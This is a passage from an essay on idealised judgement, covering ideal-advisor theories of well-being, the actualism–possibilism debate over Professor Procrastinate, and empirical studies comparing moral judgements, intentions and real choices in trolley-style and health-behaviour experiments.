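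Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an advisor is very hard to imagine. He also suggests defining full information more modestly, as everything the person is capable of knowing. Sobel points out that the British philosopher Bernard Williams required only that the person have no false beliefs, which would be enough to correct the smoker's mistake about patches. Rosati's objection is strongest for choices that would change who someone is. Giving up cigarettes is rarely one of those, and many people have also lived both with and without them.

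Rosati also doubted whether people need to care what their ideal advisors want. Suppose a woman lacks empathy and freely points out her friends' faults. Her advisor must be empathetic to understand how the friends feel, and so may want her to be gentler. The woman might be unmoved, just as someone who hates chocolate doesn't need to order chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-loving self wants her to. Norlin treats whether real people would care as an empirical question. According to Shemmer, Rosati is unsure how much force the objection has, because an advisor's view could carry authority if it addressed the concerns that made the person look for a better viewpoint. This seems right for a smoker who asks her doctor about patches, since she evidently wants an informed verdict. It is less clear for the tactless woman, who wasn't looking for a better viewpoint.

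Shemmer raises a different difficulty, about the standards the advisor should use. If John wants his neighbour to sweep their shared path more often, his wish reflects his own goals and doesn't show what is good for the neighbour. Likewise, an informed self who wanted leisure for himself and hard work for his actual self might simply be perverse. Requiring the advisor to be benevolent would make the definition of a person's good circular, because benevolence means wanting what is good for someone. Shemmer instead requires that the advice be reasonable, and that the advisor could in principle justify it to somebody the actual person has good reason to trust. He concludes that even then the account clashes with ordinary intuitions about well-being. *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (Zhuang, 2025) also argues that Railton's account can't achieve all its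 goals.

The circularity is a serious problem for anyone who wants to define a person's good without using any other notion of value. It matters less to an observer estimating what this smoker would conclude if she knew more, because the observer can assume that she wishes herself well.

### Why idealise at all

The philosopher David Enoch asks what justifies the idealisation. As Sobel presents his argument, it makes sense to replace a watch's battery before checking the time because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a good battery makes the watch a better guide to it. But if the watch's reading determined the time, a new battery couldn't make the reading more accurate, because any reading would be correct.

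Enoch thinks that accounts like Railton's resemble the second kind of watch, because on these accounts a person's desires *make* things good for her rather than just helping her find out what is good. If so, it is unclear why anyone should improve the desires before consulting them. Philosophers who base a person's good on her actual desires have a simple rationale but get the wrong answer about the doomed marriage. Those who base it on idealised desires get better answers, but Enoch suspects they do so by adjusting the account to fit a standard of value they officially reject.

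Sobel criticised ideal advisors in earlier work, but he defends idealisation here. He compares it to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers might have her cleanse her palate between flavours and make sure that toothpaste isn't affecting the first taste, so that she gets an accurate impression of each one. They don't need an opinion about which flavour she ought to prefer. Similarly, the woman who wants to marry her sweetheart wants the marriage as she imagines it, and an accurate forecast shows whether she wants the marriage as it would be.

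This is a good answer for idealisations that add information, though Enoch was not persuaded and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Sobel acknowledges that his rationale supports only idealisations that improve the forecast. Telling the smoker what patches do to her lungs clearly improves it. Making her desires more coherent, as Smith requires, is harder to justify, because someone can know exactly what two options are like and still have incoherent desires about them.

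### The squash player again

Smith argues that the ideal self should serve as an advisor, not an example to copy. He illustrates this with Watson's defeated squash player, who has an urge to hit his opponent. If the player were fully rational, he would feel no such urge and would walk over to shake hands. On the *example model*, a person should do what their ideal self would do, so the player should walk over. But if he gets that close, he will hit his opponent. On the *advice model*, a person should do what their ideal self would want them to do, given their actual failings, so the player should smile politely and leave.

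The advice model gives the better answer, and it also does so for the smoker. The smoker's ideal self could keep a packet of cigarettes for guests, but would want the actual smoker to throw it out.

Johnson (1997), in *Reasons and Advice for the Practically Rational*, argues that the example model can easily accommodate Smith's criticisms. One might, for instance, treat the player's temper as part of the situation his ideal self faces. But an ideal self who has the temper seems less than ideal, and one who lacks it isn't in the player's situation. Johnson also objects that linking reasons to advice abandons *internalism*, the view that a person's reasons must be connected to what could motivate her. Tubert, in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, replies that the ideal advisor is tied so closely to the actual person's psychology that the model can account only for internal reasons.

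Even if the advice model is right, it leaves open how many of the player's failings the advisor should take for granted. The advisor would most like the player to walk over, shake hands and keep his temper. If the player can do that but won't, it is not obvious that he should leave.

### Professor Procrastinate

Holly Smith, who then wrote as Holly Goldman, introduced the standard example of this problem in 1978. In the version told by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), a graduate student asks Professor Procrastinate to review a paper that the student will soon present as a job talk. If she accepts and writes the review, the student gets a first-rate job offer. If she declines, the student asks someone else, receives mediocre comments and gets a second-rate offer. If she accepts and never writes it, the student gets no offer. Procrastinate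 is perfectly able to write the review. But if she accepted, she would freely fail to write it. Suppose the outcomes have these values:

| What Procrastinate does | Value |
|---|---|
| Accepts and writes the review | 10 |
| Declines | 5 |
| Accepts and never writes the review | 0 |

According to *actualism*, a person ought to do whichever of the acts available to her would actually lead to the best outcome. The outcome would be worth 0 if Procrastinate accepted and 5 if she declined, so she ought to decline.

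According to *possibilism*, a person ought to do something if it is part of the best series of actions she can perform over her life. The best series open to Procrastinate is worth 10 and begins with accepting, so she ought to accept. Actualists can agree that she is able to write the review, but they disagree with possibilists about whether it matters that she won't.

Philosophers in this debate usually assume that there is a definite fact about what Procrastinate would do. If there is only a probability *p* that she would write the review, accepting has an expected value of 10*p*, which is more than the 5 from declining only if *p* is above one half. A professor who writes four in ten of the reviews she promises would do better to decline, since accepting has an expected value of 4.

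Actualism in this simple form has the awkward consequence that Procrastinate ought to do two incompatible things. She ought to accept and write the review, because doing both would produce 10 and the result will otherwise be worth at most 5. But she also ought to decline. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, two leading actualists, accept this result. They think that what a person ought to do depends on which options are being compared, so she ought to decline if the options are accepting and declining, but ought to accept and write if the options are complete plans. They must therefore reject the principle that someone who ought to do two things together ought to do each of them. Other actualists, including Goldman, restrict the theory so that the conflict never arises.

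Douglas Portmore has defended a compromise called *securitism*. On this view, a person ought to follow the best course of action that she can secure now. Roughly, she can secure a course of action if some intention she could form now would lead her to carry it out. What Procrastinate ought to do then depends on why she would fail. If she would put the review off next week no matter what she resolved today, the best she can secure is 5, and she ought to decline. If a firm decision today would lead her to write the review, but she would in fact accept without making one, she can still secure 10, so she ought to accept and write it.

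| | No decision today would get the review written | A firm decision today would, but she won't make it |
|---|---|---|
| Actualism | Decline | Decline |
| Possibilism | Accept | Accept |
| Securitism | Decline | Accept |

(The actualist verdicts are those about accepting or declining, since Jackson and Pargetter would add that she ought to accept and write.)

Portmore adds that the attitudes an agent needs must be reasonable for her to have. In his example, a man can make sure at two o'clock that he eats a healthy meal at six instead of pizza, but only by coming to believe that his life depends on it. That belief would be irrational, so securitism doesn't require him at two o'clock to eat the healthy meal.

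Cohen and Timmerman (2016) argue for a view of this kind in *Actualism Has Control Issues*. In their example, a sadistic doctor can cure a patient completely with two shots of one drug or partially with two shots of another. Any other treatment kills the patient. The doctor is about to give him nothing. If she started the complete cure, she would withhold the second shot, but if she started the partial cure, she would give it. So actualism implies that she should start the partial cure.

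Cohen and Timmerman point out that actualists treat the doctor's present and future behaviour differently, even if she has exactly the same control over both. Actualists say she should treat the patient even if she is about to do nothing, but that she needn't start the complete cure if she would withhold the second shot. This does look arbitrary, but a securitist can avoid it by holding her later behaviour fixed only if she can't settle it now.

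### Vices and disasters

A common objection to actualism is that it excuses people from duties because of their own vices. If a student asked a conscientious professor for the same favour, she ought to accept, because she would write the review and produce 10. Procrastinate escapes this duty merely by being unreliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a more extreme example of a murderer who could kill nobody, but who will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today. Actualism implies that he ought to kill someone today.

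Actualists reply that ignoring what people would do is worse. Accepting is the first step of both Procrastinate's best plan and her worst, and if she accepted, she would carry out the worst. Jackson and Pargetter can add that the murderer still violates a more important obligation, to kill nobody on either day. This makes the verdict less shocking, but they still have to say that he ought to kill someone today rather than not do so.

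Securitism is open to the same objection. In a case from Timmerman and Cohen's *Moral Obligations*, Gabi has $500. If she still has it tomorrow, she will be able to use it to save three lives or to buy a games console. Nothing she resolves today would make her save the lives, though tomorrow she could do it just by deciding to. She knows she would buy the console, so she buys it today to avoid doing anything wrong tomorrow. If she is responsible only for what she can secure now, she does nothing wrong by buying it, and most people would think that lets her off too easily.

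Possibilism faces the opposite problem, because it can require people to take the first step towards a disaster. Suppose that accepting and not writing the review were worth −1,000 instead of 0, perhaps because it would end the student's career. The best plan would still be worth 10 and begin with accepting, so possibilism would still require accepting, however bad the likely outcome.

Possibilists answer by distinguishing unconditional from conditional obligations. Procrastinate ought, unconditionally, to accept and write the review, but given that she won't write it, she ought to decline. The main dispute is whether she therefore has an unconditional obligation to decline once it is clear that she won't write it. Possibilists say no, because she could still write the review, and her refusal to write it shouldn't release her from the duty to accept. This is a reasonable way to assess her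 conduct, but it is much less helpful to her when she is answering the student's email and expects not to write the review.

The same issue arises when nobody else's interests are at stake. Christopher Woodard describes a nervous flyer who would benefit from taking a flight but would not board the plane if he bought a ticket, so buying one seems foolish. Woodard thinks that if the flyer's likely failure to board matters here, a person's likely failure should matter in moral cases too. The possibilist Michael Zimmerman replies that the flyer controls whether he boards, so he ought to buy the ticket and board. This treats the two kinds of case alike, but few people who knew he would waste the ticket would agree that he should buy it.

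Critics also argue that if Procrastinate asked a friend what to do, the friend should tell her to decline. Fred Feldman, another possibilist, accepts this but denies that the advice would be true. He imagines a child who always does the opposite of what he is told. If hundreds of lives depend on the child turning right, we should tell him to turn left, even though he ought to turn right.

Feldman is right that useful advice can be false, so the advice model is better understood as being about what the ideal self *wants* the person to do than about what it would tell them. Everyone wants the child to turn right. But the friend's advice to Procrastinate is different, because the friend does want her to decline if she is going to break her promise, and to accept if she would keep it. So the advice model does not settle the dispute by itself.

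Possibilism can be too lenient as well. Suppose Andy could give money to charity tomorrow whether he spends tonight playing video games or reading the philosopher Peter Singer, and the two plans would be equally good. But he will give the money only if he reads Singer. Possibilism permits him to play video games, since that is part of one of the best plans open to him, while actualism requires him to read Singer.

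### Two kinds of "ought"

Each theory seems right about part of Procrastinate's case. Accepting and then not writing is worse than declining, yet declining doesn't make her conduct acceptable. In *Actualism and possibilism*, Timmerman and Cohen propose that "ought" has two moral uses. In the simple form of their proposal, a person *morally* ought to follow the best plan she can carry out, but *practically* ought to do what will minimise her wrongdoing, given her shortcomings. Procrastinate morally ought to accept and write the review, and practically ought to decline. If she declines, she has minimised her wrongdoing, but the student can still fairly complain that she should have helped.

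They develop the idea in two ways. In one version, only the moral "ought" is an obligation. In the other, both "oughts" are obligations, and the more demanding one depends on the character the person would have now if she had always done the best she could ensure at the time. The second version resembles the example model, except that the ideal self is someone she could have become. Oddly, it requires a person who has just come into existence with a bad character to do no more than the best she can ensure now, because she has no past failures to correct.

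Distinguishing two "oughts" does more than relabel the disagreement, because the proposal specifies which "ought" should guide the decision and explains why people feel pulled both ways. It also helps with the squash player's case: in the practical sense he ought to leave, even though a friend could reasonably say afterwards, "You should have shaken his hand."

### Judgements that survive the counter-arguments

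None of these accounts offers a way to observe an idealised judgement, such as that of Lonnie's advisor. In *A formal framework for deliberated judgment*, Cailloux and Meinard (2019) try to define an ideal that researchers can test by questioning the actual person. They work in decision analysis, where analysts help clients make difficult choices. A client's *deliberated judgement* is roughly the set of positions she would consider well grounded if she took all the relevant arguments into account.

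The framework has the following parts:

- The topic is the set of propositions that the client wants to make up her mind about, such as "I should switch to patches."
- An argument is anything that can support one of these propositions or undermine support for it.
- A perspective is everything that determines how the client would react to arguments at a given moment, including the arguments she has in mind and her mood.
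- One argument *trumps* another, in a given perspective, if the client thinks that it makes the other ineffective.
- An argument is *decisive* if no argument trumps it in any perspective.

A position supported by a decisive argument has survived every counter-argument in the client's own judgement, so the analyst doesn't need to decide which arguments are good.

Suppose the smoker argues that switching to patches is pointless because they do as much harm as cigarettes. The analyst tells her that patches are much less harmful, and she agrees that this defeats her argument. Then she hears that a company selling patches paid for the research behind this claim, and decides that the analyst's argument no longer counts. If she later learns that independent researchers found the same thing, she may change her mind again. The framework allows for these reversals by separating what she thinks in at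 least one perspective from what she thinks in all of them.

The analyst shows her two arguments and asks whether the first trumps the second, the second trumps the first, or neither does. Her answer is observable, but it reveals only her current perspective. If she says that a counter-argument succeeds, that single answer refutes the claim that the argument it attacks is decisive. No number of answers can prove the claim, because she might answer differently tomorrow or in response to an argument that the analyst hasn't thought of. Cailloux and Meinard treat an account of someone's deliberated judgement as a model that analysts can check against such answers, much as scientists test other hypotheses.

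This improves testability, but it leaves hard choices about idealisation, such as which arguments to include. Cailloux and Meinard allow either the arguments available around the time of the decision or every possible argument, including those that nobody has discovered. They expect analysts to use the available ones in practice. In Huck's town, the available arguments might all have favoured turning Jim in. Huck's deliberated judgement could then be as bad as his actual one, although the wider set might have changed his mind.

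Moods cause another difficulty. During a craving, the smoker may think "one more won't hurt" defeats every argument for stopping. If that moment counts as one of her perspectives, none of her arguments for stopping is decisive, however firmly she accepts them the rest of the time. The analyst could exclude cravings, but would then be deciding which states of mind are fit to judge from. Watson made a similar decision when he looked for people's values in their "cool" moments.

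### Choosing a target

Anyone who models what a person should choose has to decide which judgement the model should represent. Suppose a program drafts Procrastinate's email replies, and she thinks she should agree to write the review because she expects to write it on time. If the program is meant to follow her current judgement, it should accept. Its designers could find out that judgement just by asking her.

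The designers might instead aim at the verdict she would reach if fully informed. Economists who practise preference purification have a similar aim: they reconstruct the preferences someone would have acted on had they reasoned without error. So do researchers who idealise people's moral judgements about who should receive a donated kidney. But full information doesn't settle what Procrastinate should do. She would know that accepting and writing is the best plan, and also that she won't write. The designers would still have to choose between the best plan open to her and the best advice given that she will carry out only part of that plan.

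The reward function can be the same for both judgements, with the outcomes worth 10, 5 and 0 to her. The difference is in the planner that the model uses to predict what happens after she accepts. Accepting leads to 10 with a faultless planner but to 0 with her actual one, which makes declining better. To give good advice, a model therefore has to represent what she values separately from how she will behave.

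If Procrastinate knows her own habits, she may take the good advice and decline every request. An observer who assumes that she would always keep her promises will then wrongly infer that she values declining more than helping students. She declines because she cares about the students and doesn't trust herself to keep her promises.

Her failings may also be easier to change than they look. Suppose she has a 40% chance of writing the review if left alone, and a 70% chance if she lets the student phone her every morning until it is done. Accepting is worth 4 without the phone calls and 7 with them, ignoring the nuisance. If the designers had treated her 40% record as fixed, the program would have recommended declining.

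## How well judgements and intentions predict behaviour

The program that answers Professor Procrastinate's email needs to know whether she will write the review, and the obvious way to find out is to ask her. Kang and Camerer point out in *fMRI evidence of a hot-cold empathy gap* (2013) that companies likewise forecast sales by asking consumers what they would buy, and that economists use surveys to put a dollar value on clean air.

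Psychologists have tested how well such answers match behaviour, but they have asked different questions. Some ask whether an act is morally acceptable, which is only part of a person's better judgement, since that may also depend on self-interest or loyalty. Others ask what the person would do, and the answer is a prediction that may or may not reflect an intention. None of the experiments below measures an idealised judgement, so they all concern the last three of the four steps: better judgement, intention and choice.

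### "Is it acceptable?" and "Would you?"

Tassy, Oullier and colleagues (2013), in *Discrepancies between judgment and choice of action in moral dilemmas*, gave 240 students a questionnaire with 24 dilemmas. Nine were everyday choices, such as whether to repair a television or buy a new one for the same price. The other 15 were moral dilemmas about whether to harm one person or a few to help a larger number. After each dilemma the students answered yes or no to "Is it acceptable to…?" and "Would you…?", so the experiment compares a moral judgement with a predicted choice.

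On the everyday dilemmas, the students gave the sensible answer to each question 89% of the time. On the moral ones, they called the sacrifice acceptable in 43% of cases but said they would make it in 51%. So in at least 8% of cases, a student expected to do something they had just called unacceptable. The true share may be higher, because any cases where a student called the sacrifice acceptable but wouldn't make it would offset these in the totals.

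Four groups of 30 students read versions that differed in who the victim was:

| Potential victim | Sacrifice is acceptable | Would make the sacrifice |
|---|---|---|
| Parent, sibling or child | 38% | 30% |
| Cousin, uncle or similar | 42% | 40% |
| Close friend | 43% | 49% |
| Someone with no close tie, such as the baker | 50% | 58% |

The differences in the first and last rows are statistically significant but go in opposite directions. In the other four groups, Tassy and colleagues varied how many people would benefit, from fewer than four to hundreds or thousands. Larger numbers made the students more willing to sacrifice someone, and the effect was equal for both answers.

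The first row need not involve any conflict. Calling an act acceptable means that it is permitted, and people leave many permitted acts undone. A woman could think it acceptable to sacrifice her brother to save five strangers, yet refuse to do it without contradicting her beliefs. The last row is better evidence of a conflict, since those students expected to do something they thought was not permitted. Tassy and colleagues connect the result with akrasia, but even the last row doesn't quite show akrasia. Someone can think an act morally wrong and also think it the best thing to do overall, and the students weren't asked whether they thought this.

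Tassy and colleagues take the differences as evidence that judging and choosing rely on partly separate psychological processes. In *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, Colman, Gold and Pulford mention the simpler possibility that people consider more than moral permissibility when they decide what to do. This explains the first row well, because love for a brother is an obvious further consideration.

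### Cars for other people

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) surveyed Americans online about how driverless cars should behave if they had to kill either their passenger or several pedestrians, and which of these cars they would buy. Its six surveys mostly compare people's moral judgements with their own estimates of how likely they are to buy, which are close to intentions.

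In the first survey, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another survey, approval averaged only 23% when the sacrifice would save a single pedestrian. In a third, 259 people imagined themselves in the car with a companion, such as a family member, and still tended to rate the sacrifice as moral. But when they rated their likelihood of buying a car from 1 to 100, the median was 19 for one that would minimise deaths and 50 for one that would protect its passengers.

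The fourth survey gives the cleanest comparison because its 267 participants used the same scale for every question. They divided 100 points among several ways of programming a car, first by how moral each was, then by how comfortable they were with other people's cars working that way, and finally by how likely they were to buy such a car. A car that would kill its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality, 50 for other people's use, and 33 for likelihood of buying.

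These people's answers are consistent, though they may sound hypocritical. One buyer's choice of car hardly affects the number of deaths on the roads, but it could matter a great deal to her own family. She can think that everyone would be better off if all cars minimised deaths and still think that she should buy the one that protects her children. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, a situation in which each person is tempted to leave the sacrifice to others. Nobody in the surveys said that they themselves ought, all things considered, to buy the self-sacrificing car, so the surveys can't show that anyone was unwilling to do what they thought they should.

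The usual remedy for a social dilemma is a law that binds everyone, but the participants disliked that too. In the last survey, the median likelihood of buying a driverless car was 59 without a law requiring it to minimise deaths and 21 with one. Bonnefon and colleagues worry that such a law could cause more deaths than it prevented, by putting people off cars that are safer in other ways. They also warn that attitudes at the start of a public debate may not last. Because of the same split, a driving agent trained on human feedback could behave differently depending on whether its developers ask people what is moral or what they would ride in.

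### Imagined and real shocks

Surveys about driverless cars and sacrificed relatives don't measure what people would really do. To find out, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, set up a real version of the trolley problem, in which a bystander can divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one. Students came one at a time into a room with two cages, one holding five mice and the other a single mouse. An experimenter told them that in 20 seconds the five mice would get a very painful but non-lethal shock, unless they pressed a button to send it to the single mouse instead. (In fact no mouse got a shock.) Of the 192 students who faced the cages, 16% let the time run out. Another 83 students only read a description of the choice, and 34% of them said they would not press the button.

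The main comparison is between one group's predicted choices and another group's real ones. The students who faced real mice were more willing to cause harm to prevent a greater harm than the other group's predictions suggested.

All the students had also rated, on a five-point scale, how morally appropriate it would be to sacrifice someone in ten imaginary dilemmas. In the group that imagined the mice, each extra point on the scale roughly doubled the odds that a student would promise to press the button. In the group that faced the mice, each point raised the odds of pressing it by about a third, an effect too small and uncertain to distinguish from chance. Bostyn and colleagues concluded that answers to imaginary dilemmas have little value for predicting behaviour. But students who approved of sacrifice in the imaginary dilemmas did have fewer doubts about their decision and felt less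 uncomfortable making it.

The conclusion about prediction went beyond the data. Evans and Brandt pointed out that a clear relationship in one group and an unclear one in another does not show that the relationships differ. When they tested the difference directly, it was not statistically significant. In *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, Bostyn and Roets (2019) accepted that the experiment had too few participants to settle the point and called it an important but "far from conclusive" step.

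Colman and colleagues raise a more basic objection. Bostyn and colleagues wanted to know whether moral judgements predict behaviour, but they collected moral ratings of other dilemmas and never asked anyone whether it was right to shock the one mouse. So the experiment can't identify a student who thought she should press the button and didn't, or one who pressed it while thinking it wrong. It does show that one group's predictions about this choice didn't match another group's behaviour.

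Colman and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which they asked for moral judgements about a real decision. Participants could change which children in a Ugandan orphanage lost a meal, by clicking a switch in one version or by dragging a child's photo into the path of the threat in another. More people thought it permissible to use the switch than to drag the photo, but the numbers who did each did not differ significantly. Judgements of permissibility differed from actions overall, but people's opinions about which act was right were related to what they did. This is some evidence that moral judgements influence behaviour without determining it.

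The orphanage experiments also complicate the result with the mice, because people were less willing to intervene when the meals were real than when they were imaginary. With real meals, 80% of British participants and 49% of Chinese participants clicked the switch to save five children's meals, which meant one other child lost theirs. With imaginary meals, 91% and 73% said they would. Bostyn and Roets reply that the two situations are quite different. Students in the mouse experiment believed they were causing pain to animals in front of them, whereas the meals were an extra benefit, provided by the experiment, that children on another continent would receive weeks later. That might explain the reversal, but nobody has tested it by varying these features one at a time.

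### A second round

In a later experiment, reported in *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues (2025) had 794 participants decide whether to let two volunteers receive a real, painful shock or redirect it to a third. The volunteers were working with the experimenters. According to Bostyn's account, *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, participants had answered a set of imaginary dilemmas two weeks earlier, and to redirect the shock they had to walk up to the third person and press a button on that person's shoulder.

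This study again compares answers about imaginary cases with real choices, but this time in the same people. The earlier answers moderately predicted what participants did, according to the research paper, though Bostyn elsewhere calls the connection "only very modest". Either description implies a stronger link between imaginary dilemmas and behaviour than the experiment with the mice did.

Participants then watched the shocks and faced the same choice again. About a third switched, mainly to spread the pain more evenly. One explained, "I consciously decided to do the opposite of what I had done before." Bostyn reports that a participant's first choice did not predict the second. This is consistent with two-thirds of people making the same choice twice. If 80% of people redirected the shock in each round, and the two rounds were unrelated, 32% would switch.

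Recording only the number of people shocked would make a third of participants look inconsistent in their values, because by that measure the options were the same in both rounds. Their explanations suggest that their values were consistent but took in more than this number. Some cared about fairness, and by the second round one person or pair had already suffered. Others thought that two people would find the pain easier to bear together, or didn't want to be responsible for choosing a victim. Someone who redirects the shock might therefore be trying to minimise harm or to share it fairly. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a critique of research on moral dilemmas, objects to classifying every decision to act as utilitarian and every decision to do nothing as a principled refusal to cause harm.

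The link between imaginary and real choices can also last for years. Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, recruited 301 people who had answered imaginary trolley problems four to five years before. This time the trolley threatened other participants' one-dollar bonuses, and some of the decisions had real consequences. People who had always minimised deaths in the earlier study were about 13 percentage points more likely than others to always minimise lost bonuses. In scenarios with bonuses on both tracks, where someone had to lose one, the difference was about 7 points and the evidence for it was weaker. A dollar is also a small stake, and most people minimised the losses anyway.

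### Money against someone else's pain

In all of these dilemmas, the person choosing has nothing obvious to gain. In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) studied a more familiar conflict, between keeping money and sparing someone pain. They gave each of 20 participants £20 and told them that another volunteer was about to receive 20 electric shocks. Participants could spend up to £1 per shock to weaken it, and £1 would stop it completely. They could keep whatever money remained, multiplied by a random number up to ten. They watched the other person's hand react on what they believed was a live video.

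Another 26 people read a description of the situation and said what they would do. On average, they said they would keep £1.53, whereas the people who faced the real choice kept £12.52. FeldmanHall and colleagues had also asked 88 people to guess how the two groups would differ, and 74% expected the real choice to make participants less willing to harm the other volunteer.

The difference is too large to dismiss, but some of it probably comes from how the question was asked. In the written version, participants chose between spending their £20 to prevent all the shocks and keeping the money. Only 7% said they would keep any, and the average of £1.53 is what one would expect if two people out of 26 kept everything and the rest kept nothing. Participants in the real version made 20 separate decisions and could compromise each time, for example by paying 40p to make a shock milder, and all of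 them kept some money. Someone who would give up all £20 in an all-or-nothing choice might still keep £8 if they could compromise.

In a second study, FeldmanHall and colleagues found that people's answers moved closer to real behaviour as they were given more detail about the imaginary situation. This suggests that people had predicted badly in part because a short description left out things that would affect them, such as the appeal of actual money.

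Like the first experiment with mice, the study by FeldmanHall and colleagues compared predicted choices with real ones. It asked a different group what they would do, and didn't ask what anyone judged acceptable. Tassy and colleagues later described the participants as having agreed to inflict more pain than they judged acceptable, but the study doesn't show this, because a participant who kept £12 might have thought it acceptable or might have felt ashamed with every shock.

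### From intention to action

Research on health and habits usually measures intention more directly, by asking people what they plan to do, and later checks whether they did it. People with stronger intentions to exercise do exercise more, but that alone doesn't show that the intention causes the exercise. Someone who has run every morning for years intends to run tomorrow and probably will, perhaps mostly out of habit.

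*Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) avoids this problem by combining 47 experimental tests in which researchers strengthened the intentions of one randomly chosen group and not another. It measures effects with *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread among individuals. The interventions changed intentions by 0.66 and behaviour by 0.36. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the treated group had a stronger intention than about 75% of the untreated group, but scored higher on behaviour than only about 64% of them. So strengthening people's intentions does tend to change their behaviour, though by much less than it changes the intentions themselves.

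*The Intention-Behaviour Gap in Physical Activity* (Feil, Fritsch and Rhodes, 2023) combined 25 samples, with nearly 30,000 people in total, and counted how many acted as they intended. About 48% of those who intended to be active failed to follow through, while only about 4% of all participants were active without having intended to be. Not intending to exercise therefore predicts behaviour better than intending to does. The exact size of the gap depends on how researchers define following through. Someone who planned to exercise for 150 minutes a week and managed 130 may be counted as having failed.

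Similarly, most attempts to quit smoking fail. But we can't tell from either result whether the people who failed still thought, at the time, that they should go through with it. Some will have changed their minds, and others will have been prevented by something like flu.

One remedy with considerable evidence behind it is the *if-then plan*, or implementation intention. The person decides in advance when, where and how to act, as in "If it is Tuesday and I have finished work, then I will go straight to the pool." The familiar situation is meant to prompt the action, so that she doesn't have to remember it or argue with herself again. Gollwitzer and Sheeran combined 94 tests in 2006 and found that such plans improved people's success in reaching their goals by 0.65 on the same scale. *The When and How of Planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2024) covered 642 tests and found effects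 from 0.27 to 0.66, depending on the kind of outcome. The plans worked better for people who were strongly motivated and who rehearsed them.

Effects outside the laboratory can be much smaller. Milkman, Beshears and colleagues (2011), in *Using Implementation Intentions Prompts to Enhance Influenza Vaccination Rates*, studied letters that a company sent its employees about free flu jabs. Among employees who got an ordinary reminder, 33.1% had the jab. The rate was 4.2 percentage points higher among those whose letter also invited them to write down a date and time, an effect size of only about 0.1. But the invitation cost almost nothing to add, nobody checked whether employees wrote anything down, and many of them may never have intended to have the jab, in which case a plan could not help them follow through.

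### Choosing for later and choosing for now

*Harnessing Our Inner Angels and Demons* (Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman, 2008) reviews research on conflicts between "want" options, which are more attractive in the moment, such as an action film or ice cream, and "should" options, which have more long-term benefits, such as a documentary or vegetables. People tend to choose more "should" options when the results lie in the future, and more "want" options when the results are immediate.

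The same three researchers tested this with customers of an Australian DVD rental company in *Highbrow Films Gather Dust* (2009). They report that customers kept "should" films longer than "want" films. Customers returned a pair of films in the reverse of the order they had rented them about 12% of the time, and the probability was 1.3% higher when they had rented the more "should"-like film first. For example, a customer might rent a documentary before a thriller, but watch and return the thriller first.

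An effect this small would hardly help anyone predict what a particular customer will watch, but it comes from the ordinary behaviour of paying customers who didn't know that psychologists would study their film habits. The effect also shrank as customers gained experience, which suggests that some learned to allow for their own habits. The same team found a similar pattern in online grocery orders, where customers generally ordered a larger share of vegetables and a smaller share of ice cream when delivery was further in the future.

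These studies compare an earlier choice, which is close to an intention, with a later one. They don't measure what people judge best, even though they use the word "should". The researchers classified the films, and a tired nurse who puts off a documentary about famine may think she should watch a comedy tonight. Researchers would have to ask her whether she regards the delay as a mistake, or see whether she changes her choice when given the chance, as some experiments on revised choices do.

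### How the question makes or hides a gap

Most of these experiments would have found a different gap if the researchers had worded their questions differently. "Is it acceptable?", "Would you do it?" and "How likely are you to buy it?" are different questions, and a person can answer no to one and yes to another without any failure of will. To measure someone's better judgement, a researcher would do best to ask "Which option should you take, all things considered?", and would have to ask it about the same options the person then faces, close to the moment of choice. *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real* (Gold, Pulford and Colman, 2014) compared moral judgements about an imaginary dilemma with judgements about a matching real one, in which people who had taken part in a quiz could lose their winnings, and found that the judgements differed. So if someone approves of an act on paper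 but refuses to do it in the laboratory, she may have judged the real case differently.

Asking for a judgement first can also alter the choice. A student who has just called an action unacceptable may hesitate to say that he would do it, which would hide part of the gap that Tassy and colleagues were looking for. *Decoupling Judgment and Decision Making* (Oral, Dragicevic and colleagues, 2023) avoided this problem by giving the two tasks to different people. Using the same kinds of charts, some of the 601 participants judged which option was better, while others made a decision, such as whether to buy a player for a fantasy sports team. The first of the two experiments was inconclusive. In the second, the decisions were slightly more accurate than the judgements, the opposite of what the researchers expected. The judgements concerned probabilities rather than right and wrong, but they show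 that people can think better when making a decision than when giving an opinion.

Using separate groups has its own drawback, because averages can hide what individuals do. Suppose 60 out of 100 people judge that they should press a button. If 20 of them don't press it and 20 of the other 40 do, 60 people have pressed it. The averages match, although 40 people acted against their judgement. Correlations can also hide a gap between intentions and behaviour. If every smoker in a survey smokes exactly five more cigarettes a day than she intends to, intentions perfectly predict who will smoke more than whom, but nobody does what she intended.

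People also change their answers to look good. Bostyn and colleagues suggest that this might be why more students refused to shock an imaginary mouse than a real one, since refusing to cause harm makes a good impression. Wanting to look good can also affect behaviour. An experimenter stayed in the room while students decided about the real mice, and some may have pressed the button because they thought it was expected of them. FeldmanHall and colleagues asked their participants whether they had felt watched and found no significant link between feeling watched and how much money they kept, but only 15 people answered.

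Real stakes give more weight to whatever was hard to imagine beforehand. That varies from case to case, so they don't push everyone towards selfishness. When £20 was at stake, it was probably the money. When five mice were about to be shocked, it may have been the sight of the larger group, or the discovery that pressing a button felt less dreadful than expected. Colman and colleagues cite research suggesting that people who feel calm misjudge how strong emotions will affect them, and that they can overestimate how bad an unpleasant feeling will be. These errors could make people either bolder or more timid than they predicted. So it would be a mistake to correct every survey answer in the same direction, for example by assuming that people are always a little less generous than they say.

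## Whether people regard their deviations as mistakes

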